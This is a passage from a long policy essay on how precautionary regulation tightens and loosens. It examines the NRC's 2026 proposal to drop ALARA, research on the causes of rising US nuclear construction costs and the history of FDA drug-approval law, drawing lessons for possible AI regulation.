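| Public limit | 0.1 rem a year, or up to 0.5 with approval | 0.1 rem a year, or more with approval and no fixed maximum |
| Constraint on emissions | 0.01 rem a year | 0.025 rem a year |
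| Duty below the limits | ALARA | A "graded approach" |

Under the graded approach, each duty begins at a set dose. A plant must train workers likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and must monitor those likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. The NRC plans to issue guidance under which a company could refuse any further measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem, provided doses stay within the legal limits. The company would not have to do this calculation for doses to the public below 0.025 rem a year. If the plant had to do the calculation, the first filter in the earlier example would still pass and the second would still fail, but the company could cite official guidance when it declined to buy the second.

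The easier route to 10 rem lets workers use allowance left over from earlier years. A worker may receive 25 rem in any five-year period. If she has received 1 rem in each of the last four years and 1 rem so far this year, she has 20 rem left. But the NRC would let her receive only 9 more this year, because the total for one year could not exceed 10.

The NRC's main reason for these changes is that ALARA had become too subjective. Nobody could tell when a plant had done enough, and inspectors could enforce the duty selectively. The NRC considered explaining the original meaning again but concluded that this would not be a lasting solution, so it decided to remove the term. It also gave a reason unrelated to radiation, citing a national energy emergency and global competition in energy-intensive technologies "like artificial intelligence". In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule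 eliminating ALARA* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that the agency was not "lowering the standard for safety".

Critics of the loosening include the AI Now Institute, a research group that objects to weakening nuclear oversight to supply AI companies with power, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC's own proposal contains some of the best evidence for their side. Under the linear model the NRC still endorses, raising the emissions constraint from 0.01 to 0.025 rem would raise the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer from about 0.04 percent to 0.09 percent for a person who received the full amount each year for 70 years. Both risks are small beside the 20 percent background risk, but the second is 2.5 times the first before rounding. Newer research also suggests that radiation may cause cataracts at lower doses than scientists once believed, and American and international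 specialists have recommended a lower limit for the eye. The NRC called those findings preliminary and kept the old limit.

Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, said that any change should follow the best available science and keep the public's trust. It said it would judge the rule partly by whether the United States kept its reputation for nuclear safety.

The expected savings are surprisingly small if ALARA was as expensive as Devanney suggests. The NRC estimates that the industry would save $9.53 million a year. The United States has about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, so even if all the savings went to power plants, they would amount to roughly one cent per megawatt-hour. But the estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC couldn't quantify, and existing plants have already paid for their shielding. A new plant might save much more, although that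 depends on what makes nuclear plants expensive to build.

News coverage up to late November 2026 reported no final version of the rule. By then the NRC had completed other rules under the same order, and final versions can differ from proposals. In one of those rules, the NRC dropped some of its planned restrictions on people who challenge reactor licences, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

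### A release after fifty years

If the NRC finishes the rule, one of the favourite examples of those who support Lee's claim that regulation moves in only one direction will contradict it. The example would fit Higgs's version better, in which restriction retreats only part of the way, because the dose limits, the linear model and the duties to train and monitor workers would remain. Existing plants could also keep their ALARA programmes. Many of them chose to spend more than the NRC's formula required, and some may continue to do so, in which case practice would loosen long after the written standard did.

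How the change came about also supports a modest version of the ratchet claim. The NRC refused to drop ALARA in 2021 and proposed to drop it in 2026. It had not found that radiation was any less dangerous, but a president had ordered it to reconsider. Officials who fear blame for repealing a safety rule have less to fear when the White House has told them to do it. ALARA is therefore good evidence that elected politicians can undo a precautionary standard, but not that an agency will do so on its own when the costs become clear.

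Fifty years is also a long time to wait, and a company that gave up on a reactor in 1985 gains nothing from a reform in 2026. Opponents of an AI law could therefore accept that a future government may repeal it and still object to passing it.

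## What made nuclear plants expensive

Large American reactors that opened in the early 1970s typically cost about $170 million. Those that opened in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion, although consumer prices had risen only by a factor of 2.2 since 1973. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who gave these figures in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), blamed regulators for most of the increase. Devanney and other critics make the narrower claim that ALARA, the duty to keep reducing radiation doses, raised costs. Cohen could be right even if ALARA added almost nothing, because regulators also wrote rules on earthquakes, emergency cooling and quality control.

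### Why the estimates differ

A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if it could be built in one night, including labour, materials and engineering but not interest. Total cost adds interest on money borrowed during construction. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites government figures in which interest made up about 35 percent of total cost for reactors begun in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. If a plant's overnight cost triples while its interest share grows by that much, its total cost rises about five and a half times. Researchers studying the same reactors can therefore report very different increases depending on which cost they use.

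Inflation makes the cost of delay look larger than it is. If a company spends money evenly during construction, the average dollar accrues interest for half the construction period. Taking twelve years instead of seven therefore adds two and a half years of interest. At 15 percent interest, this adds 42 percent to the cost. But if inflation is 11 percent, the real interest rate is only about 4 percent, and the delay adds about 10 percent.

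Cohen's best-known claim is that tighter regulation quadrupled the cost of a reactor "quite aside from the effects of inflation". He reached this figure by combining a doubling in construction costs, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation, with a doubling in the final bill due to longer construction. But the second doubling depended heavily on inflation. Cohen's multiplier for interest and rising prices rose from 1.17 for a plant started in 1967 to 3.2 for one started in 1980, as annual inflation rose from 4 to 12 percent. He also attributed all of the delay to regulation.

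### Reactors against coal plants

Coal plants are a rough control for nuclear plants because their builders hired from the same trades, bought much of the same steel and borrowed at similar rates. NRRI (1980), a research institute for state utility regulators, reported that nuclear plant costs had risen by an average of nearly 18 percent a year over the previous decade, and that coal plant costs had also risen.

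Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and then a prominent opponent of nuclear power, ran regressions on the costs of 46 reactors and 116 coal units from the 1970s. He used what companies had actually paid, while the Department of Energy relied on engineers' estimates. *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff 1985) reported that a reactor cost 1.05 times as much as a coal plant of the same capacity in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. For plants built in the 1980s, the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.5. A reactor's cheaper fuel could make up for a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.4.

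Komanoff estimated that the real cost of reactors rose about sixfold from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. If reactors had stayed at 1.05 times the cost of coal plants, their cost would have risen only about 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold. So roughly 57 to 70 percent of the increase was specific to nuclear power.

That is not the same as the share due to regulation. Komanoff blamed safety requirements that were new or more strictly applied, and managers who failed to cope with them, and the coal comparison can't separate the two. The comparison also subtracts too much, because part of the increase in coal plants' costs came from pollution rules that required equipment such as sulphur scrubbers.

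### Strict rules and unstable rules

Komanoff complained in 1985 that most discussions of nuclear costs did not distinguish strict rules, which demand a lot, from unstable rules, which change while people are trying to follow them.

Cohen cited a study which found that regulatory requirements raised the amount of steel in a plant of the same output by 41 percent between the early and late 1970s. Concrete rose by 27 percent, piping by 50 percent and electrical cable by 36 percent. Even if every cost in the plant had risen as much as the piping, the plant would have become only 50 percent more expensive. Most of the cost increase must have come from the extra work needed to design, install and check each part.

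His comparison of labour costs suggests where that work went. It uses estimates that the engineering firm United Engineers made for the Department of Energy. The estimates cover the typical reactor then under construction, a small group of the cheapest reactors, and a coal plant.

| Labour cost in 1987 (dollars per kilowatt of capacity) | Median reactor | Best reactors | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
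| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 56 |
| Field supervision | 320 | 65 | 50 |
| All other labour | 790 | 425 | 414 |
| Total | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

Labour on the median reactor cost $1,000 per kilowatt more than on a coal plant, but on the best reactors it cost only $140 more. The best reactors had to meet the same federal safety standards, so strictness alone can't explain the $860 difference. More than half of that $860 went on engineers and supervisors, who deal with redesign.

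From 1976 to 1988, the cost of the median reactor, excluding interest and price rises during construction, grew by 13.6 percent a year. Costs grew by 8.4 percent a year for the best reactors and 7.7 percent for coal plants, while prices in general rose by 5.7 percent. At those rates, after inflation, the median reactor became about 2.4 times as expensive, the best reactors 1.35 times and coal plants 1.25 times.

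Cohen attributed the expense to "regulatory turbulence". Regulators issued new rules when walls were already up, and crews sometimes had to chip out finished concrete to fit new equipment. Some builders added features to meet rules that they expected but that were never issued. If two pipes got in each other's way, a supervisor could once simply move one a few inches. Later, he had to ask the engineers at head office, who recalculated the effects of vibration and earthquakes while welders stood idle.

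The table doesn't prove that turbulence caused the whole $860 gap. United Engineers chose the best group because its costs were low, so those projects may also have had better managers, easier sites or more luck.

Local opposition was another source of instability. Linda Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on their cost. She blamed the licensing commissions' inability to settle certain issues. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) linked pro-environmental attitudes and policies to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, though it described this as only suggestive evidence about local opposition.

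The difference between strict rules and unstable ones matters for the ratchet claim because a strict rule settled before construction may cost less than a milder one that officials keep revising. Bernard Cohen thought American rules were both strict and unstable. He wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only ever tightened them, even when experience showed that early requirements had been excessive. Later research found, for example, that emergency cooling systems worked better than expected. Cohen attributed the tightening to public fear, not new science.

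His account leaves out some of the safety problems. The Regulatory Assistance Project (2008), which advises energy regulators, lists design shortcomings discovered in those same cooling systems in 1971, a 1975 fire that destroyed safety cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and cases of cracked pipes and failed fuel cladding. Regulators therefore did some of their tightening in the 1970s in response to faults that engineers had found in real plants.

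### Where the money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the overnight cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase, even though the reactor model had not changed. In 1988, the cost database's compilers gave several reasons, including the growing number of safety rules, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, but they didn't say how much each had added to the cost.

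Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of the growth in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, and another 30 percent to research and development, which included a new design with a much thicker steel shell. They attributed the remaining 40 percent or so to other declines in on-site performance.

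The first 30 percent covers only materials and labour for the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so it shouldn't be treated as regulation's share of the whole rise in nuclear costs. The calculation leaves out the building's share of indirect costs. It also counts some effects of regulation, such as those of detailed federal standards for placing concrete, as research and development. These omissions suggest that regulation's true share was higher. But inspectors may have interfered more with containment than with a turbine hall, because containment is a plant's largest safety structure.

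The same study found that between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel nuclear workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by 50 percent. Productivity in construction as a whole fell much more slowly. Interviews with nuclear workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems managers could have prevented, such as overcrowded work areas and clashing crew schedules. A survey of six sites attributed 27 percent of the unproductive time to a lack of materials and tools, which has little to do with safety rules.

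Komanoff now supports nuclear power and puts even more weight on management. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), on his website, he summarises a new paper he wrote with James Boucher. They forecast that future American reactors will have an average overnight cost of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half what Georgia Power spent on the two newest reactors at its Vogtle plant. Komanoff calls the company a serially incompetent manager. If he is right, a badly run project can cost twice as much as an ordinary one in the same country, but his lower figure is only a forecast.

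### Before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power in the United States was in trouble before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, which is where some accounts of its decline begin. By 1974, according to the economist Lucas Davis, American utilities had 54 reactors running and 197 on order. Bernard Cohen wrote in 1990 that they would never complete any of the reactors they had ordered since 1974. Many cancellations and cost overruns came before the accident. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, a report by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

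Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of electricity as it left the plant for 99 reactors, including construction, interest, fuel and operation. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite this study as evidence that costs rose both before and after the accident. But Koomey and Hultman mainly wanted to test forecasts for new reactors against the historical record, so their totals don't show how much of the rise regulators caused.

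The timing rules out the accident as the original cause of rising costs, but it doesn't rule out regulation. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to Komanoff's 1981 count, cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, a 2026 review from AEI, a free-market think tank. Cancelled orders don't measure cost alone, because growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock and utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind.

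The accident then further increased costs and delays for plants already under construction, about a third of the American fleet. AEI cites a finding that these plants had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants completed before the accident and took 2.2 times as long to build. It attributes the extra cost to redesign and rework, and describes rule changes during construction as the best-documented cause of America's rising nuclear costs.

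But costs were already climbing. Komanoff estimated that from the early 1970s they rose 14 percent a year after inflation, a rate that multiplies a cost by 2.85 in eight years, so comparing earlier plants with later ones can't show how much the accident added. Bernard Cohen, who blamed regulators for almost all the other cost increases, thought that the safety improvements engineers derived from the accident raised costs by only a few percent. The improvements may have been cheap to include in a new design but very expensive to add to a half-built plant.

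### Other countries and the Navy

The 2.8 figure comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). The paper covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in several countries, including the United States, France, Japan and India. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France and covered only 26 percent of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus concluded that only the United States had seen dramatic cost increases.

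Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest. They also accused Lovering and her co-authors of choosing data selectively, and thought that early demonstration reactors made the data misleading. The omission of interest is a serious problem for estimating what nuclear power costs customers. It matters less for finding out why plants became expensive, since interest depends on inflation and credit markets as well as on the plant.

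France built 58 reactors between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. Komanoff found that their real cost rose by 3 to 4 percent a year, far less than the 14 percent he found for the United States, and he attributed part of the difference to building many identical reactors at once. French costs grew fairly slowly, though they did not fall, even with strict safety regulation and a publicly owned builder.

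South Korea is the most useful case for judging ALARA, because its regulators apply the same standard. Its construction costs fell by about 40 percent, according to AEI, so ALARA alone can't be enough to make reactors steadily more expensive. It may still have added to the cost of each Korean reactor, and Korean inspectors may have interpreted "reasonable" less strictly. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from the Korean utility and were not independently audited, according to IFP, another American think tank.

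The US Navy applies ALARA as well, and it has kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers since the 1950s. This is weaker evidence, because the Navy doesn't have to sell electricity at a competitive price or defend each reactor at a public licensing hearing. Its record shows that an organisation can build reactors steadily under ALARA, but it doesn't show that ALARA is cheap.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries that had built 58 percent of the world's power reactors. He found that costs fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose rapidly. In the United States, plants were already running over budget before 1975, when the NRC wrote ALARA's cost-benefit test for reactor releases, so that test can't have started the trend, though it could have added to costs later.

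### How much regulation explains

Regulation probably explains between one-third and two-thirds of the real rise in American overnight costs from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. The lower figure is close to the share that Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed to safety interference in the containment building. The upper figure is near the top of the coal comparison's range for nuclear-specific costs, which include bad management as well as regulation. Both figures are judgements, since one comes from a small part of the plant and the other from a comparison with an imperfect control. Unstable rules probably raised costs more than strict ones did, because the best reactors met the same standards at much lower cost.

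Better data might not produce a single correct figure for how much of the cost was due to regulation, because rule changes and bad management made each other more expensive. Suppose a new rule costs $10 million at a site where the engineers have finished their drawings, and $50 million at one where the builders started pouring concrete before the drawings were done. The builders would have avoided the extra $40 million if the rule had stayed the same or if they had waited for the drawings, so one analyst could attribute it to the NRC and another to the builders without either making an arithmetic mistake.

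None of these studies isolates ALARA's effect on construction costs. ALARA could have raised them by requiring thicker shielding, more filters or more space around radioactive equipment, but nobody has separated those costs from the rest of the plant's. The changes Cohen described in most detail concerned pipes, cables, earthquake calculations and inspections, and regulators would have had reasons to demand those even without a duty to reduce routine doses. ALARA therefore accounts for an unknown part of the costs that regulation added. Showing that it made nuclear power expensive would require estimating the cost of the same reactor with and without the features ALARA required.

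## How drug approval grew stricter after disasters

Drug law grew stricter through statutes, mainly those Congress passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. This makes it easier to see what each step added than it is for ALARA, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says grew stricter through the way companies and inspectors applied it.

### Three laws

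The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act banned interstate trade in misbranded and adulterated drugs, according to *100 Years*, Agres's short history of the FDA. In 1912 Congress banned false therapeutic claims on labels. But companies could still sell new drugs without permission, and officials could act only after a company had broken the law.

In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved an early antibiotic in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. The product killed 107 people. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had described the ingredients accurately, and its only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a name the rules reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

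The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act made companies show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would copy this power to stop a product before sale. But under the 1938 law, officials had 60 days to act on an application, which they could extend to 180. If they didn't, the application "automatically became approved", in the FDA's words.

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments removed the time limit and made companies prove that a drug worked.

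| Law | What a company had to show before selling a new drug | What happened if officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | The company could sell it |
| 1938 | That it was safe | The company could sell it after 60 days, or 180 at most |
| 1962 | That it was safe and effective | The company could not sell it |

The 1938 law seems to have done little damage to innovation. Crawford, who is generally critical of the FDA, pointed out that the next fifteen years or so were the golden age of antibiotics, when American death rates fell faster than at any other time in the century. Most of the argument about over-regulation is therefore about the 1962 amendments.

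### How a bill about prices became a safety law

The 1962 law began as an inquiry into drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959. Their main theme, according to the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, was that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs, promoting them with exaggerated claims and charging high prices. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that, with luck and good promotion, even a foul-smelling plant gum "can be made to look like a wonder drug". Kefauver concluded that the government should check companies' claims about a drug before doctors and patients wasted money on it.

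His bill was stalled, according to PharmTech, until the effects of thalidomide became known in 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. Newspapers made her a hero, and Congress passed the amendments that October.

Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the 1938 law. A proof-of-efficacy rule wouldn't have helped her, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The scandal thus helped pass a rule against a different harm, paying for drugs that didn't work. This is scope creep, since Congress had created the approval system in 1938 to keep unsafe drugs off the market.

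Other parts of the 1962 law did address problems that the scandal exposed. Thalidomide had reached some American doctors as an experimental drug, and hardly anyone supervised such experiments. The amendments gave the FDA control over clinical trials and required researchers to obtain patients' informed consent. Safety and efficacy are also harder to separate than the history suggests, because a patient who takes a useless drug instead of one that works can die.

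The 1938 law had a similar history. In 1933 the FDA asked for a complete revision of the 1906 act, which led to a five-year legislative fight. In both cases the disaster determined when Congress acted, but much of what it passed had been proposed years earlier. Bills that are now stalled, including the parts unrelated to accidents, are therefore useful evidence of what a law passed after an AI accident would contain.

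### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want to sell more drugs when they expect a larger market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have already developed. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962, using prescriptions and spending on doctors to measure the size of the market, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

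He then estimated the value of the missing drugs. Before 1962, each year's new chemical entities were worth about $52 million a year to patients beyond what they paid for them. Afterwards, the figure was about $10 million. The $42 million loss recurs every year that people would have used the missing drugs, and at a 10 percent interest rate its present value is $420 million.

The law might still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were mostly useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have given up on a useless drug within four years. But the new chemical entities of 1960 to 1962 held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch and the same share three years later. Their relative price fell slightly, and he used this to calculate that patients had wasted only $0.4 million in the first year. After allowing for this waste and for changes in demand over time,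 he estimated a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

The projection is open to question. The number of new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery. But fifteen years of data can't rule out the possibility that chemists had already made the easiest discoveries and the number would have stayed at about 27 even without the law. In that case, the law would account for only about 11 of the 25 missing drugs a year.

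A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support, because a worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This relative decline probably had a cause specific to the United States. But Britain is an imperfect control, because it set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide and many British firms developed drugs with American sales in mind.

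Peltzman's estimate of waste is weaker. Doctors may go on prescribing a useless drug for years because many patients recover anyway and doctors credit the drug. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. Reviewers judged about 30 percent of the products they assessed to be ineffective. Many of those were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main calculation excluded, but the result still suggests that doctors and patients were slow to find out what worked. His calculation also left out safety, so it doesn't count any injuries that the law prevented through better-run trials.

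The amendments very probably reduced the number of new drugs. Whether patients were worse off overall is much less certain, because that depends on how quickly doctors recognise a useless drug.

### Delay and the rising cost of research

The 1962 law also made delay easier, because a drug now stayed off the market until officials approved it. Under the 1938 rules, a drug was approved automatically if they did nothing.

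The insulin story that Crawford used to illustrate officials' fear of blame comes from this period. In 1982 an FDA team was ready to recommend approval of human insulin made with genetically modified bacteria only four months after the company applied, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. The FDA still approved it that October, about five months after the application. The story is good evidence of one supervisor's motives, but it does less to show that such motives usually prevailed.

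In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues argued that drug regulation worked as a "regulatory ratchet". Each drug scandal tightened the rules, they wrote, and "the ratchet is rarely loosened", even where loosening would probably be safe. Their example was the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. They thought it probably added little to safety but ended the development of some promising drugs.

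Scannell and his colleagues were trying to explain why the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had fallen. Scannell later summarised the decline as roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, or a halving about every nine years. They proposed four causes, including cautious regulators. The other three were the need for a new drug to improve on all the good, cheap ones already available, companies' habit of adding staff and money to projects, and too much faith in testing huge numbers of chemicals against a single biological target.

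Scannell and colleagues didn't calculate how much of the decline in productivity each cause explained. The timing suggests that regulation was not the main cause, since productivity was already falling before 1962 and kept falling after 1992, when the FDA was getting much faster.

### How strict the standard should be

Whether the FDA is too strict depends partly on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) applied a version of the two-error rule to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. A conventional drug trial has a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, so a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. Allowing a higher rate lets through more useless drugs but blocks fewer good ones.

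They scored the harm of each error between 0 and 1. The harm of refusing a good drug was the severity of the disease, which they calculated from its deaths and disability relative to the number of people who had it. The harm of approving a useless drug was 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They assumed that half of the drugs entering trials work, then looked for the trial size and false-positive rate that would do the least total harm to patients, including those in the trial.

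| Disease | Severity | Least harmful false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, refusing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so patients should accept the approval of many useless drugs. For prostate cancer, refusing a good drug does slightly less harm than approving a useless one. The usual 2.5 percent limit on the chance that a useless drug is approved was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give optimal limits of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

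The "too lax" results apply only if one trial is enough, and for decades the FDA usually asked for two. According to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial but only about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two. The second figure is far below the best rate for any of the 25 diseases, so on this model a strict two-trial rule was too cautious for all of them.

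But the model probably overstates the benefits of leniency. If the FDA accepted a false-positive rate of 28 percent, companies would have a reason to test drugs they didn't much believe in, and fewer than half of the candidates would work. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, which was Kefauver's original complaint.

### What later laws loosened

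Congress has never repealed the 1962 requirements, but it has often eased the burden they place on companies. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases. These incentives helped companies meet the standard of proof without lowering it, so the act hardly counts as a reversal.

The changes of 1992 went further. People with AIDS had protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because they knew which drugs were waiting for approval and expected to die before getting them. They were visible victims of delay, whereas the usual account of officials' incentives depends on such victims being invisible.

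In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each drug application. In return, the agency hired more reviewers and promised to meet review deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. The deadlines restored some of the time pressure that Congress had removed in 1962, although a drug still isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA and the industry renegotiate the deadlines each time.

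The FDA also created accelerated approval in 1992. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can use this pathway by showing that a drug improves a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as tumour size, expected to predict a benefit to patients. The company then runs a further trial to confirm the benefit.

The use of surrogate endpoints then spread beyond the accelerated approval programme. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals, most of which were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. An exception for urgent cases had become ordinary practice, which shows that rules can also loosen gradually.

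In 1997 Congress told the FDA that it could accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 told it to consider how data from ordinary medical care could support new uses of approved drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies per approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. The data begin in 2016, so they can't show whether the Cures Act caused the fall or whether it had already begun.

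### Aduhelm and the case against speed

Kaplan worries that fewer studies mean weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness. Critics most often cite Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It later found that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. Almost all the FDA's outside advisers opposed approval.

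In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, using accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. About a third of patients on the high dose in the trials had developed swelling in the brain. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

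Aduhelm shows that officials who are supposed to fear wrong approvals more than anything can be persuaded to risk one. Later evidence gave some support to the choice of surrogate. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to Leqembi, another drug that removes amyloid, after a trial found that it modestly slowed patients' decline. The stronger criticism is that the FDA approved Aduhelm after two contradictory trials instead of waiting for a third.

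Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by making it easier to withdraw a drug that fails its trial. Congress was again tightening the rules after a scandal, as it had in 1938 and 1962, but this change was much smaller. It targeted the weakness that Aduhelm had exposed and left accelerated approval in place.

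### One trial or two

The FDA has since become still more flexible. In September 2025 it announced principles for speeding up the approval of drugs for ultra-rare diseases, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. It has also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine the results of a new trial with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) notes that medical device makers have had such guidance since 2010.

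In February 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default for approval. They argued that two badly designed trials can give false assurance, and that a single pivotal trial already costs between $30 million and $150 million. Deva Puranam, a life sciences adviser quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review, replied that regulators would mistake lucky results for breakthroughs.

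The change was smaller than it looked, because 66 percent of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 already relied on a single trial, according to a count cited by BioSpace. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the number of such approvals might not rise by much. He thought the real change was that the FDA would now have to say why it needed a second trial, whereas companies once had to argue that one was enough.

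Even that default is now in doubt. Both men have left the FDA, and they had announced it in a journal article without issuing a policy document. In June 2026 the agency published a revised draft of its guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), the draft treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine route to approval but not as the default, and reviewers would still decide case by case. The FDA took comments until 22 September.

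Officials can also loosen one demand while tightening another. In the same month as the one-trial article, Prasad's centre refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with what the centre considered the best available standard of care. A week later, the centre agreed to review it on condition that Moderna run another study in older adults after approval.

The 1962 standard is therefore still law, but less evidence is now needed to meet it. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a phrase as open-ended as "reasonably achievable". Drug reviewers have mostly used that latitude to ask for less, whereas nuclear inspectors used it to ask for more. But FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so after another disaster like thalidomide, a future commissioner could go back to asking for two trials without waiting for Congress.

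## When strict rules were loosened

Crawford illustrated the regulatory ratchet with nuclear power, drug approval, environmental review and research ethics boards. Someone arguing that rules rarely loosen will naturally pick rules that took decades to loosen. He left out the American rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one species into another. Those rules were very strict in 1976, but in July 1981 officials exempted research on the bacterial strain that scientists used in about 80 percent of the experiments.

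### The pause and the first rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared it might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

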